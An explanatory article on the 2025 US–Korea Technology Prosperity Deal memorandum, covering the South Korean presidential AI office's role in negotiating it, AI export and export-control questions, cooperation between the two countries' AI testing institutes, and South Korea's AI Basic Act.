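# The US–Korea Technology Prosperity Deal and South Korea's presidential AI office

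## What was signed in Gyeongju and how the presidential AI office helped negotiate it

The US–Korea Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding in which the United States and South Korea set out plans to cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) and other advanced technologies. The two governments signed it on 29 October 2025, during President Donald Trump's state visit to Gyeongju, South Korea. Michael Kratsios signed for the United States as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and head of the Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry), signed for South Korea. Ha Jung-woo, who was then President Lee Jae-myung's senior secretary for AI, spoke at the ceremony. The memorandum is not legally binding and provides no funding.

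"Technology Prosperity Deal" is Washington's name for a series of such memoranda. Britain signed the first in September 2025, and Japan signed in the same week as South Korea. Sweden followed in May 2026 (White House, *Technology Prosperity Deal Between the United States and Sweden*, 2026). McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, described the two Asian deals as very similar to the British one. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, in *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, judged Japan's slightly broader because it includes fusion energy and some network standards. Only the Korean one mentions advanced manufacturing.

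### What the memorandum covers

The memorandum has two parts, one on AI and one on what the governments call trusted technology leadership. The AI part opens in high style. AI, the two governments write in a passage that appears in IANS's *S. Korea, US sign cooperation deal on AI, space, mobile networks*, "promises a new golden age of innovation", with healthcare, advanced manufacturing and education as the examples. Then comes a single sentence with six lines of work, which Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025) reproduced:

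- "pro-innovation" policy frameworks for AI, meaning rules that leave companies room to develop and sell it;
- the export of trusted AI technology stacks, a stack being the chips, data centres, models, software and applications that together make a working AI system;
- AI-ready datasets, which are collections of data in a state that developers can use for training without much further work;
- stronger enforcement of technology protection, the broad term for keeping sensitive technology away from unwanted recipients;
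- shared work on industry standards, in which each country's AI testing institute has a part;
- the digital wellbeing of children.

That sentence contains no deadline, budget or named project. Its verbs are "developing", "promoting", "strengthening" and the like, so a single meeting of officials could count as progress on most of the six items. The White House announcement, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*, put a different item first for Korea, working with Korean officials to reduce operating burdens on technology companies and digital platforms. It listed no similar item for Japan.

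The second part covers many fields in little detail. On research security, or protecting laboratories and universities from theft and covert influence, the two governments plan to analyze threats jointly and train universities and industry, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. They also want common standards for quantum technology, and compatible equipment and supply chains for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The space items are the most concrete in the document and include a place for a small Korean satellite on Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, and a Korean satellite navigation system that works with GPS. The second part also covers biotechnology and pharmaceutical supply chains, exchanges of researchers, and larger joint projects in basic science.

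### Legal status

The memorandum calls the two governments "Participants" that "intend" to act. Diplomats avoid the treaty terms "parties" and "shall" when they do not want to create legal duties. The memorandum also expressly states that it is not legally binding. If either government does nothing under it, the other has no legal claim and no tribunal to go to.

Hoodline summarised the remaining terms. The memorandum takes effect on the date of the last signature, so it applied from the day of the ceremony and needed no vote in either legislature. The two countries can modify or end it through mutual decision and written notice. Cooperation must also stay within each country's laws and international obligations. This last term matters most in practice. An official in Seoul cannot waive a Korean statute by citing the memorandum, and an American exporter who needs a licence to ship chips still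 needs it.

McKenzie reported that neither the Japanese nor the Korean deal commits any money, so research agencies on both sides would have to pay for joint projects from their existing budgets. Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists, who worked on international science policy at OSTP and the State Department, told McKenzie that new cooperation might have to go through the full proposal and review process in each country. Tangible results could then be years away. He thought the memoranda could still lead to significant collaboration, given enough support and commitment.

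The White House calls the deals "bilateral agreements". Donovan thinks they are not formally international agreements, since they bind nobody, and that they resemble the quantum cooperation statements of the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. The US government's cataloguing fits that view. The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes presidential papers, filed the text among joint statements, as the White House's *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding*. The three-page text carries a note that no original was available to verify it against.

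Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'* traced the memorandum back to the two countries' formal science and technology agreement of 1992, which they extended in 2023 for another ten years. Donovan said that the drafters had explicitly designed the new deals not to conflict with such agreements. So the 1992 agreement still provides the legal basis for joint research, and the memorandum adds a list of political priorities.

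Earlier in 2025, the US State Department had abolished its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, which negotiated and oversaw thousands of research agreements with other countries. When the memorandum was signed, the US government therefore had fewer people whose job was to follow up on such agreements. Bloomingbit reported at the time that a first meeting would take place in Washington in 2026. In February 2026, the two governments agreed to launch a working group, according to Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group*.

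### The AI Future Planning office

The Science Ministry had the formal role on the Korean side, but the presidential office's AI Future Planning office also took part in the negotiations. It works under the senior secretary for AI and future planning, a post Lee Jae-myung created in June 2025, the month he became president. The office coordinates the ministries' work on AI and reports to the president's chief of staff for policy, who oversees economic and social policy.

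The Science Ministry runs the research programmes, holds most of the budget and administers the country's AI law. Other ministries have their own AI projects, from defence to health. The AI Future Planning office, which coordinates their work, does none of this itself, but it can call together the officials responsible for AI in each ministry and has direct access to the president. A foreign government that wants to know what Seoul will do on AI across all its departments therefore has good reason to approach the office first.

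Lee chose Ha Jung-woo as the first head. Ha came from Naver, the company behind South Korea's most popular search engine, where he had led AI research. He was also the country's best-known advocate of "sovereign AI", the idea that a nation's own companies should train AI models on its language and data so that it does not depend entirely on foreign suppliers. Naver had built a large Korean-language model on that principle. Bae, the minister, had led AI research at LG, another Korean group with its own models.

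Both men were therefore dealing with an American counterpart whose main aim was to sell American AI abroad. That aim is partly compatible with sovereign AI, since even a strict version of sovereign AI needs processors that South Korea does not make, and Korean companies produce much of the memory used in American AI hardware. But the two aims conflict when a Korean ministry or hospital must choose between a Korean model and an American one, and the deal's six lines on AI contain no rule for that choice.

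### From August to October 2025

The first known contact on the subject between the office and OSTP was on 4 August 2025, when Ha, less than two months into the job, met Kratsios in South Korea. Kratsios was there for a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers on digital policy and AI. He and Ha discussed "full-stack AI export", which means selling AI abroad as a complete package of chips, data centres, models, software and applications. Kratsios met Bae the next day.

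The order of the meetings suggests that Washington regarded the presidential office as a counterpart in its own right, though the one-day difference may only reflect three people's schedules. The subject of Ha's discussion with the man who later signed the memorandum is better evidence, because they talked about exports of complete AI packages, which became one of the memorandum's six lines.

It is not known whether a draft existed in August. The British deal, the first of the series, was more than a month away, so the August talks may have been about exports in general. Lee and Trump held their first meeting in Washington on 25 August, the date given in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting with President Lee* (2025). In the two months between that meeting and the signing, the United States finished its deal with Britain and prepared the one with Japan.

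The Science Ministry announced the memorandum on the morning of 29 October, as reported in Financial News' *Republic of Korea and United States to Strengthen Cooperation in Emerging Technologies* (2025). Ha was to attend the ceremony with Kratsios. In a speech there, Ha said the two countries had decided to put "direction over speed, trust over control, and cooperation over competition", IANS reported. Kratsios answered that the deal reflected Washington's respect for South Korea as a technology partner. "Trust over control" is hard to reconcile with a document in which both governments promise stricter enforcement of technology protection. Ha may have been hinting at how Seoul hoped Washington would apply that promise to South Korea.

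The office took part in the August talks and the ceremony, but what it did in between is much less clear. The only official account of the drafting is a White House press release, *The Republic of Korea Joins First Lady Melania Trump’s Fostering the Future* (2025), which says OSTP developed the deal "in coordination with the Office of the First Lady". It doesn't mention Ha's office or any other Korean body, but it is about one of Melania Trump's projects, so the White House had no reason to credit anyone in Seoul.

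Still, the American account is believable, if incomplete. The very similar texts signed with several countries point to a common template, which must have come from the one government that signed them all. The line on children's digital wellbeing almost certainly came from the American side too. It fits Fostering the Future Together, an international coalition that Melania Trump launched at the United Nations General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. Technology companies in the coalition offer educational tools to participating countries free or at very low cost. South Korea joined through the memorandum, and the White House called the deal the first of its kind under the coalition. Because the coalition did not exist in August, that part of the text probably dates from the last weeks before the signing.

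Korean officials must have contributed to other passages, since an American template would hardly have included the Korean navigation system or the small satellite on Artemis II. But the Science Ministry and the Korean space agency handle those subjects, so their inclusion is little evidence of what the AI office did. No public evidence shows who proposed which words in the AI passages, what Seoul asked for and did not get, or whether Ha's staff or Bae's ministry handled the text from day to day. It is fair to say that the office helped negotiate the deal, but the evidence does not show that it wrote the text or led the negotiations.

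### What each government wanted

Washington's reasons are easier to establish because it had published them. In July 2025 the Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan*, its national AI strategy, with international diplomacy and security as one of three pillars. The plan argues that if American companies do not supply other countries with complete AI packages, Chinese companies will. It recommends exporting these packages to allies and persuading them to tighten their controls on exports to China. Two of the memorandum's six lines, on exports and technology protection, closely match these recommendations. Ha and Kratsios met less than two weeks after the plan was released.

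"We reject global governance of AI innovation," Kratsios said in Japan in the week of the signings, in a speech that McKenzie quoted, and he presented bilateral agreements as the alternative. A bilateral text benefits the larger country, which can offer each partner much the same terms, one at a time, without smaller countries banding together to change them. Because the text is not binding, it also needs no Senate approval, but a later administration in either country can drop it just as easily.

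The White House announced the memorandum in a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Brings Home More Billion Dollar Deals* (2025), alongside a $36.2 billion Korean Air order for 103 Boeing aircraft and a plan by Amazon to invest $5 billion in South Korean cloud infrastructure by 2031. The first item in the fact sheet's description of the memorandum is "U.S. AI exports", but the memorandum itself refers to the export of trusted AI technology stacks without specifying a nationality.

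Seoul described the same document in grander terms. According to MLex's *South Korea, US to upgrade collaboration in key sectors like AI, biotech* (2025), the Science Ministry expected it to help secure leadership in global competition and spoke of widening the partnership into a technology alliance. The government had promised to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers, so joining Britain and Japan in the series of deals was valuable in itself. South Korea also needed processors, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips for training large AI models. Because Washington decides which countries may buy the best ones, good relations with the White House help protect South Korea's access to them, even when an agreement doesn't promise any chips.

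The third Korean motive was embarrassment over the US Department of Energy's decision to put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Staff at the department's national laboratories need extra review before they can host visitors from a listed country or start a project with them. South Korea was in the lowest category, and the listing did not forbid cooperation. But the list also includes China, Russia and North Korea, and the news caused an outcry when it reached Seoul in March. The South Korean foreign ministry attributed the decision to security problems at a laboratory and denied that foreign policy was involved.

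Asia Business Daily presented the memorandum as a relief for those worries. It probably was one as a political signal, since signing a science pact with South Korea showed that the White House was not treating the country as a suspect. The passages on research security also address the kind of problem the foreign ministry had named, and they give Korean officials a regular occasion to show that their laboratories are safe. However, the Department of Energy keeps the list and did not sign the memorandum, so it would have to decide separately to remove South Korea.

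## AI exports and export controls

Two of the six lines on AI concern exports. According to the text quoted by Hoodline, the governments intend to work together on "promoting the export of trusted AI technology stacks" and on "strengthening the enforcement of technology protection measures". South Korea shares the US interest in selling AI technology abroad. Stricter enforcement is more awkward for South Korea because Washington directs it mainly at China, where Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory chip makers, also have factories.

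### What each government would have to do

The export line leaves nearly everything to later decisions. The US government could include Korean companies in the export packages it supports, or lend money to a foreign buyer who wants Korean parts in an American system. The South Korean government could offer export credit for joint bids. According to *AI Exports Included in Agreements with Japan and Korea*, a note by the US trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Korean text also raises the idea of joint AI export deals "across Asia and beyond" so that the region adopts a shared AI ecosystem. This proposal names no buyer or product. The export line also does not define "trusted", so a company in Seoul cannot tell whether a package built around a Korean model and Korean chips would qualify.

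In the protection line, enforcement means catching people who break existing rules. Officials check that a buyer really is a hospital or a university, trace processors missing from a warehouse, and prosecute smugglers. The line has no list of controlled items, no forbidden destinations and no quotas.

Much of this cooperation was also under way before 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, the United States launched the Disruptive Technology Protection Network with Japan and South Korea in April 2024 so that the three countries' enforcement agencies could share information and working methods. The memorandum's line could simply mean that this cooperation will continue.

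A survey of allies' export laws in The Republic of Agora (2025) found that allies' controls differ from America's only partly because allies lack legal powers. Their capacity to enforce the rules and their willingness to act also matter. A non-binding memorandum cannot give Korean officials new powers, but it might help with capacity and willingness. However, its signatories, OSTP and the Science Ministry, are poorly placed to help because the US Commerce Department and South Korea's trade ministry issue the licences for chips.

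Within a day, Washington's own consistency on export controls was in doubt. On 30 October 2025, Trump met Xi Jinping and agreed to delay extending restrictions on advanced chips to more companies, according to BowerGroupAsia. Korean companies had already faced tighter controls. In August 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants. It later gave them one-year approvals instead. Neither of the memorandum's two lines eases these restrictions.

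### The change in the White House's wording

The White House announcement of the deal now differs from the version that the press quoted on the day of the signing. *US signs collaboration agreements with Japan and South Korea for AI, chips*, a TechCrunch report (Park, 2025), quoted the announcement as promising to strengthen "both countries' export controls and enforcement". The same sentence on the White House page now has "technology protections and enforcement" but is otherwise unchanged.

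There is also a second difference: Park quoted the announcement as referring to obstacles to "innovative data localization and hosting architectures", but the page now lacks the words "localization and". A reporter might get one phrase wrong, but two differences, both in the passage on South Korea, make it more likely that somebody at the White House edited the page after publication. Only a dated copy of the original could settle that, and the reason for any edit is unknown.

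The wording matters because technology protection is broader than export controls, the laws that limit where goods, software and know-how may go. It can also include research security or the defence of trade secrets. The present version of the announcement is closer to the memorandum, whose line on protection does not mention "export controls". It still goes a little further, because it has the two countries strengthening their protections as well as enforcement, while the memorandum's line covers only enforcement. The version quoted in October is therefore poor evidence that South Korea agreed to tighten its export controls.

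### How the Japanese text differs

Japan's government agreed to more in writing than Korea's did. In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), the two sides plan on "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" and acknowledge the importance of strengthening those measures. A more detailed passage goes beyond acknowledgement and has them partner to "strengthen protection measures related to critical and sensitive technologies". Tokyo therefore accepted, in principle, that its rules might need to become stricter. The line in the Korean deal covers only stronger enforcement, although Digital Watch summarised the deal as including "enforcement of compute protection". Compute is the processing power that AI needs, so that wording would point to AI chips as a particular concern.

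The Japanese text is more explicit than the Korean one about whose AI exports the two governments will promote. It lists "Japanese and U.S. AI infrastructure, hardware, models, software, applications", together with related standards, and refers to a future "Japan and U.S.-led AI technology ecosystem". Japan's companies can point to that wording if Washington treats the deal as a sales channel for American products alone. The Korean line on "trusted" stacks gives Korean companies less support, but the Korean text adds the idea of joint deals across Asia. Neither the Japanese text nor the Korean lines specify controlled items, name adversaries or set quotas.

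These differences are small, and neither document is binding. They would matter mostly if officials argued about what the two sides had meant.

### The American AI Exports Program

Washington already had a programme for selling AI packages when it signed the memorandum. Trump set it up by executive order on 23 July 2025, the day his administration released its AI Action Plan. Under the order, companies form a consortium and propose a package with five parts:

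- hardware, along with data-centre storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security for the models and the systems around them;
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, education or farming.

The consortium must name the countries it wants to sell to and explain who would build, own and run the data centres. It must also comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting OSTP and other parts of the government. A chosen consortium can then seek federal loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and help from American diplomats. This policy was the background to Ha and Kratsios's discussion of full-stack exports in August 2025.

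Korean firms can join American packages because the order does not require every member of a consortium to be American. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios announced a National Champions Initiative to bring leading companies from partner countries into these packages. However, the Commerce Department decides which packages get support, and the memorandum gives Korean firms no right to a place and no priority over firms from Japan or Britain.

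Only part of such a package could be Korean, also because of US aims. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said one aim of the AI race was to ensure that "American-led systems are the global default". Korean memory and medical software fit comfortably into an American-led system, more so than a Korean model that replaces an American one.

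### One package, layer by layer

Suppose a group of Korean and American companies sells a system for reading medical scans to a hospital chain in Saudi Arabia. The group needs to consider both Korean and American law, but not equally at every layer of the system.

SK Hynix makes high-bandwidth memory in South Korea. This memory consists of stacked chips that supply data to an AI processor quickly enough to avoid leaving it idle. The company ships the memory to Taiwan, where a contractor joins it to processors designed by Nvidia. Before exporting it, SK Hynix has to check it against the list of strategic items under the Korean Foreign Trade Act. A separate Korean law protects the know-how for designing and making advanced memory as "national core technology". US law can also apply to memory that has never been in the United States. A December 2024 US rule covers high-bandwidth memory from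 foreign factories that use American tools or software, but only if the buyer is in China or a few other places, so it does not cover the shipment to Taiwan.

Rules that the US Commerce Department issued in 2023 require a US licence to send Nvidia's best AI processors to Saudi Arabia, wherever they are made. A Korean-owned hospital in Seoul could buy the same processors without a licence. A Korean company that assembled servers with them at home and then shipped the servers to Saudi Arabia would need US permission to re-export them, as well as clearance under Korean law.

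Data centres are the hardest case because people can use them without moving anything across a border. In the Korea Economic Institute's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, the trade compliance specialist ChangHee Kim argues that a foreign engineer with months of remote access to a large cluster of processors can gain much the same capability as someone who buys the hardware. Neither country's export law explicitly covers this, and a company may be liable for the same act in both countries or in neither. The problem also affects Korean companies that build data centres in the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export.

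Kim recommends a joint US–Korean group to define when remote access counts as a release of technology. Kim also recommends limits on how much computing power each user may consume over time. The limits would be difficult to administer and, as Kim concedes, an AI system's strategic importance also depends on data, engineering skill and the design of the model. A shared definition of "release" would be easier and a sensible use of the memorandum's protection line, since companies could know which activities need a licence.

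US export controls on AI models have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for AI chips and brought some models under export control for the first time, using the amount of computation as the threshold. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. In June 2026 the press reported a new US restriction on exporting certain AI models. Its scope and current status are not established, nor is whether it mentions the memorandum. The restriction would hardly need to mention it, since Congress gave the executive branch broad power over exports in a 2018 law. A consortium that planned to put an American model in the Saudi hospitals would have to establish the restriction's scope and status before signing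 a contract. With a Korean model, the main concern under Korean export controls would be the general rule against exports that the seller knows or suspects will serve a weapons programme.

The application, which marks suspicious shadows on scans, would usually not need a licence from either country. Both would still forbid a sale to a sanctioned buyer. If the developer had trained the software on Korean patients' scans, Korean privacy law would also apply.

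### Joining an American package or building a Korean one

Korean officials have strong commercial reasons to join the American export packages, which come with American loans and diplomatic support and include processors that foreign customers already want. Otherwise, Korean companies would have to persuade foreign buyers to try a less familiar model running on less familiar chips. Korean companies can also supply memory, which the packages need whichever model the customer chooses. Asia Business Daily reported that the Science Ministry expected cooperation on exports across the full stack, which would let Korean firms supply more than memory.

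The argument for South Korea building its own AI models rests on the risk of future US restrictions. In early March 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that would have required a licence for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country. According to the Korea Economic Institute (2026), shipments of more than 200,000 chips would have depended on the buyer's country agreeing to build AI data centres in the United States. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. A Korean hospital or ministry that relies wholly on American AI is subject to such decisions, and South Korea has no vote on them. With its own models, the country could at least keep these services running if Washington restricted access to American ones.

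South Korea is still only partly independent of American technology. In March 2026, the month of the draft rule, its government began distributing the first of a planned national pool of 10,000 graphics processors, most of them designed by American companies. Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design their own AI chips, but they depend on American design software, so US export law can apply to their sales to China.

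The Science Ministry has been stricter about foreign components in AI models than about foreign chips. It runs a competition to build a national AI model from scratch, and in January 2026 it eliminated Naver, Ha's former employer, for using a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, has announced a partnership with the ministry to explore combining AMD processors with Korean ones, so that South Korea does not depend on a single supplier.

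That division makes sense because a data centre can mix processors from several companies and replace them over time, whereas a hospital chain will probably build its services around one main model. South Korea could sell memory and applications through American packages and still keep its own models for hospitals and ministries at home, but it cannot easily ask Washington to finance a package that leaves out the American model.

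### The San Francisco declaration

By late 2026, the United States was doing much of its work with allies on AI supply chains through Pax Silica, a larger group that the State Department launched in December 2025 with South Korea among the first members. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica meeting (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean noted complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but thought it the best forum of its kind.

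In a declaration that the State Department released in San Francisco on 15 November 2026, a smaller group of members then agreed to do more to protect sensitive AI technology. The group consisted of the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) quotes, in Korean, a passage about technology that would give an adversary a significant military or intelligence advantage if the adversary stole or illegally obtained it.

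That test is clearer than the memorandum's line on protecting technology, which does not explain what makes a technology worth protecting. The declaration also defines sensitive technology very broadly. It includes software, materials and know-how, along with the parts, raw materials and equipment needed to make the products, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Most of what Samsung and SK Hynix buy and sell could therefore count as sensitive. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, so the signing did not immediately change Korean chipmakers' legal duties.

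박 and 金融界 both present the declaration as part of Pax Silica and do not mention the Technology Prosperity Deal, so there is no evidence that the declaration grew out of the memorandum. The State Department plans five working groups, and 金融界 lists their topics as pro-innovation policy, AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, a supply-chain security centre, and technology security and resilience. Pro-innovation policy and technology security are also among the memorandum's six lines. South Korean officials will have to decide whether to raise chip-licence problems with the United States alone or in a group where Japan and other members may have the same complaint.

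## Technical standards, the two AI safety institutes and rules for technology companies

Korean officials can test a foreign AI system once it reaches South Korea, and Korean law sets duties for the company that sells it. Two of the memorandum's six lines on AI relate to this testing and regulation, one on shared industry standards and one on "pro-innovation" policy frameworks.

The standards work falls mainly to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency. Korea AISI tests AI systems and studies their risks. When it announced the deal, the White House spoke of "refocusing the partnership" between the two on "metrology and standards innovation".

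The Science Ministry's account, in The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. to Jointly Foster AI, Quantum, Space, and Bio* (2025), includes "promoting safe AI innovation" but leaves out the institutes. In the White House's passage on South Korea, by contrast, safety appears only in Korea AISI's name. The memorandum itself seems to fall between the two, since Digital Watch found both safety standards and joint metrology in it.

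### What metrology means for AI

Metrology is the science of measurement. For AI, it means agreeing on how to measure what a system does, so that two laboratories testing the same system can compare their results.

Suppose CAISI and Korea AISI put the same 500 dangerous requests to one chatbot, CAISI in English and Korea AISI in Korean. The chatbot refuses 95% of the English requests and 85% of the Korean ones. With 500 requests, chance would typically shift either score by no more than two or three percentage points, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The chatbot may be less safe in Korean, or the gap may come from the way the tests were done. A translator may have made some requests sound harmless, the marking software may have mistaken polite Korean refusals for compliance, or the institutes may have run the chatbot with different settings. To find the cause, the institutes would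 have to agree on translations, settings and marking rules, and then have people in both countries mark a sample of the same answers.

Both institutes belong to an international network of government AI institutes that has encountered these problems in its own testing. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a test round in which members tested two freely downloadable models in ten languages, using 6,000 translated prompts they had produced. Korea AISI concluded that marking is inherently subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic evaluation has limits.

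### The partnership before and after the memorandum

The two institutes had little joint work of their own to refocus. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, founded the network in November 2024, and Korea AISI lists the United States among the countries that led the joint testing at the start. The first round used a model from the American company Meta and included school mathematics and reading comprehension. But the cover of *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), the full report on the ten-language round, lists South Korea as a participant and omits the United States. UK AISI's list of participants also omits the United States for the third round, held in 2025, which tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). CAISI and Korea AISI are not known to have run any tests together without other countries before the signing.

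The White House did not explain what the partnership was supposed to move away from, but CAISI's history is the best guide. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, removed "safety" from its name and told it to concentrate on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. This focus covers dangers such as hacking but gives less attention to broader social harms.

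Korea AISI was already moving in a similar direction. A week before the signing, its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said that institutes around the world were turning from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He also described cooperation in the network as strong despite the changes in US policy. The network later dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The memorandum did not start this trend, although Washington may have encouraged it.

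Since then, the two institutes' documented joint work has again taken place through the network. Its ten members agreed on a list of good practices and unsolved questions for automated tests, which CAISI presented in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. They also met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and discussed the difficulties of testing agents, according to UK AISI (2026). CAISI has worked bilaterally with the British institute, but no comparable project with Korea AISI is known.

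Korea AISI has achieved more with other partners. It and Singapore's institute tested whether AI agents could do customer service and office work without leaking sensitive data. The risk of leaks persisted even when nobody was attacking the agents (Werner, 2026, *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*). In July 2026, Korea AISI signed a cooperation agreement with its Canadian counterpart (Khan, 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*). South Korea and Britain also still use the older term "safety", promising in the *UK Republic of Korea Digital Partnership Forum joint statement* that their institutes will continue "advancing AI safety research".

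In June 2026, a Korean trade ministry affiliate agreed with the standards bodies of Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada to do preparatory work for formal AI standards, The Korea Times (2026) reported. The five will work on definitions and test methods, and try out draft standards in pilot projects. The United States is not part of the agreement. ETRI, a Korean state research institute, says its researchers also led the writing of an international standard on AI testing, and that the project took more than five years. That work therefore began long before the US–Korea memorandum.

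### Safety or trade

Supporters of the shift think measurement gives safety rules a firmer basis. A month before the signing, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that Korea AISI should test AI systems already in use in sensitive industries, monitor failures and publish the findings. Regulators could then act on how a system performs instead of how much computing power went into training it.

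When Lutnick renamed CAISI, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. NIST says CAISI's job is partly to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. This is strong evidence that the US government expects the centre to serve trade as well as safety.

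In an earlier agreement with its Korean counterpart on measurement in chemistry, physics and engineering, NIST aimed to remove non-tariff trade barriers (NIST's *U.S.-Korea Agree to Cooperate on Technical Issues to Improve International Trade*). If each country trusts the other's laboratories, a manufacturer can test a product once instead of twice. An AI company would benefit from a shared test in the same way, and Korean users would lose nothing as long as the test covered the Korean language properly.

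The two purposes would conflict if a joint test found a leading American model to be much less safe in Korean than in English. Korea AISI would have good reason to publish the result, but CAISI would have to consider whether publishing it might lead to the kind of Korean regulation that CAISI is supposed to resist. So far the two institutes have published nothing together that raises this conflict.

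### Agreements with AI companies

South Korea has also made agreements directly with AI companies. In June 2026, the Science Ministry reached an agreement on AI safety and cybersecurity with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. That month, Korea AISI also signed a memorandum with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The institute and OpenAI will help prepare a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information for safety tests that reflect Korean language and society, according to The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

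There is no evidence of a formal link between these agreements and the Technology Prosperity Deal. The agreements fit the deal's aims, but a ministry can sign them with a company without such a deal, and OpenAI had already made similar arrangements with three other countries. They may also matter more for testing than the deal does, because the companies control access to unreleased models. The Science Ministry said in August 2026 that governments had very rarely evaluated commercial models and published the results. It counted only two joint projects between the United States and even Britain, and none with Japan, Singapore and several others (Money Today (2026)).

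Tests in Korean require good Korean data, which the memorandum's line on AI-ready datasets could help supply. That line does not name a dataset or specify who could use the data. The line on children is also vague. It refers to their "digital wellbeing", which suggests protection from harm online, while the White House announced discussions on AI education and preparation for future jobs. The only specific commitment on children is South Korea's membership of Melania Trump's coalition, Fostering the Future Together.

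### The AI Basic Act

The "pro-innovation" line has to coexist with South Korea's AI Basic Act. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, combining 19 bills, and it took effect in January 2026 (OECD). Much of the Act promotes the industry, with support for research, data infrastructure and clusters of AI companies. It also provides for an AI safety institute. The main duties for companies are these:

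- They must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or "high-impact" AI, and label generated content.
- For high-impact AI, in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending, they must manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight and be able to explain results as far as is technically feasible.
- Developers of the very largest models, measured by the computation used in training, must assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents.
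- Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

The highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a large American company. The paperwork is the greater burden. ITIF wanted South Korea to replace the detailed duties for high-impact AI with measurable results that each ministry would set for its own industry.

The Science Ministry decided to impose no fines until at least January 2027 and to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. The duties have applied since January 2026, so a company that ignores them during this grace period is still breaking the law.

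This leniency did not begin with the memorandum, since the ministry was already planning a grace period in September 2025. The government also has its own reasons to regulate AI companies lightly. Reform of AI regulation is one of twelve priorities in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028. The senior secretary for AI chairs the council of ministries' chief AI officers that discussed the draft, so the presidential office was directly involved in setting this policy.

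No US official or company is known to have invoked the memorandum against the Act, but American companies have other ways to make their case. On 25 November 2026, the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea met Ha, by then vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, and discussed AI safety, cybersecurity, international standards and investment, according to *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation* (Lee, 2026).

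### Data hosting and platform rules

The White House promised to reduce burdens on technology companies in South Korea, singling out barriers to "innovative data hosting architectures" for removal. Neither aim appears in the memorandum's six lines on AI, Digital Watch's summary or the Science Ministry's account. The summaries may have left them out, and "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" is vague enough to cover almost any rule that companies object to. Still, the promise is firmly documented only as an American description of the deal.

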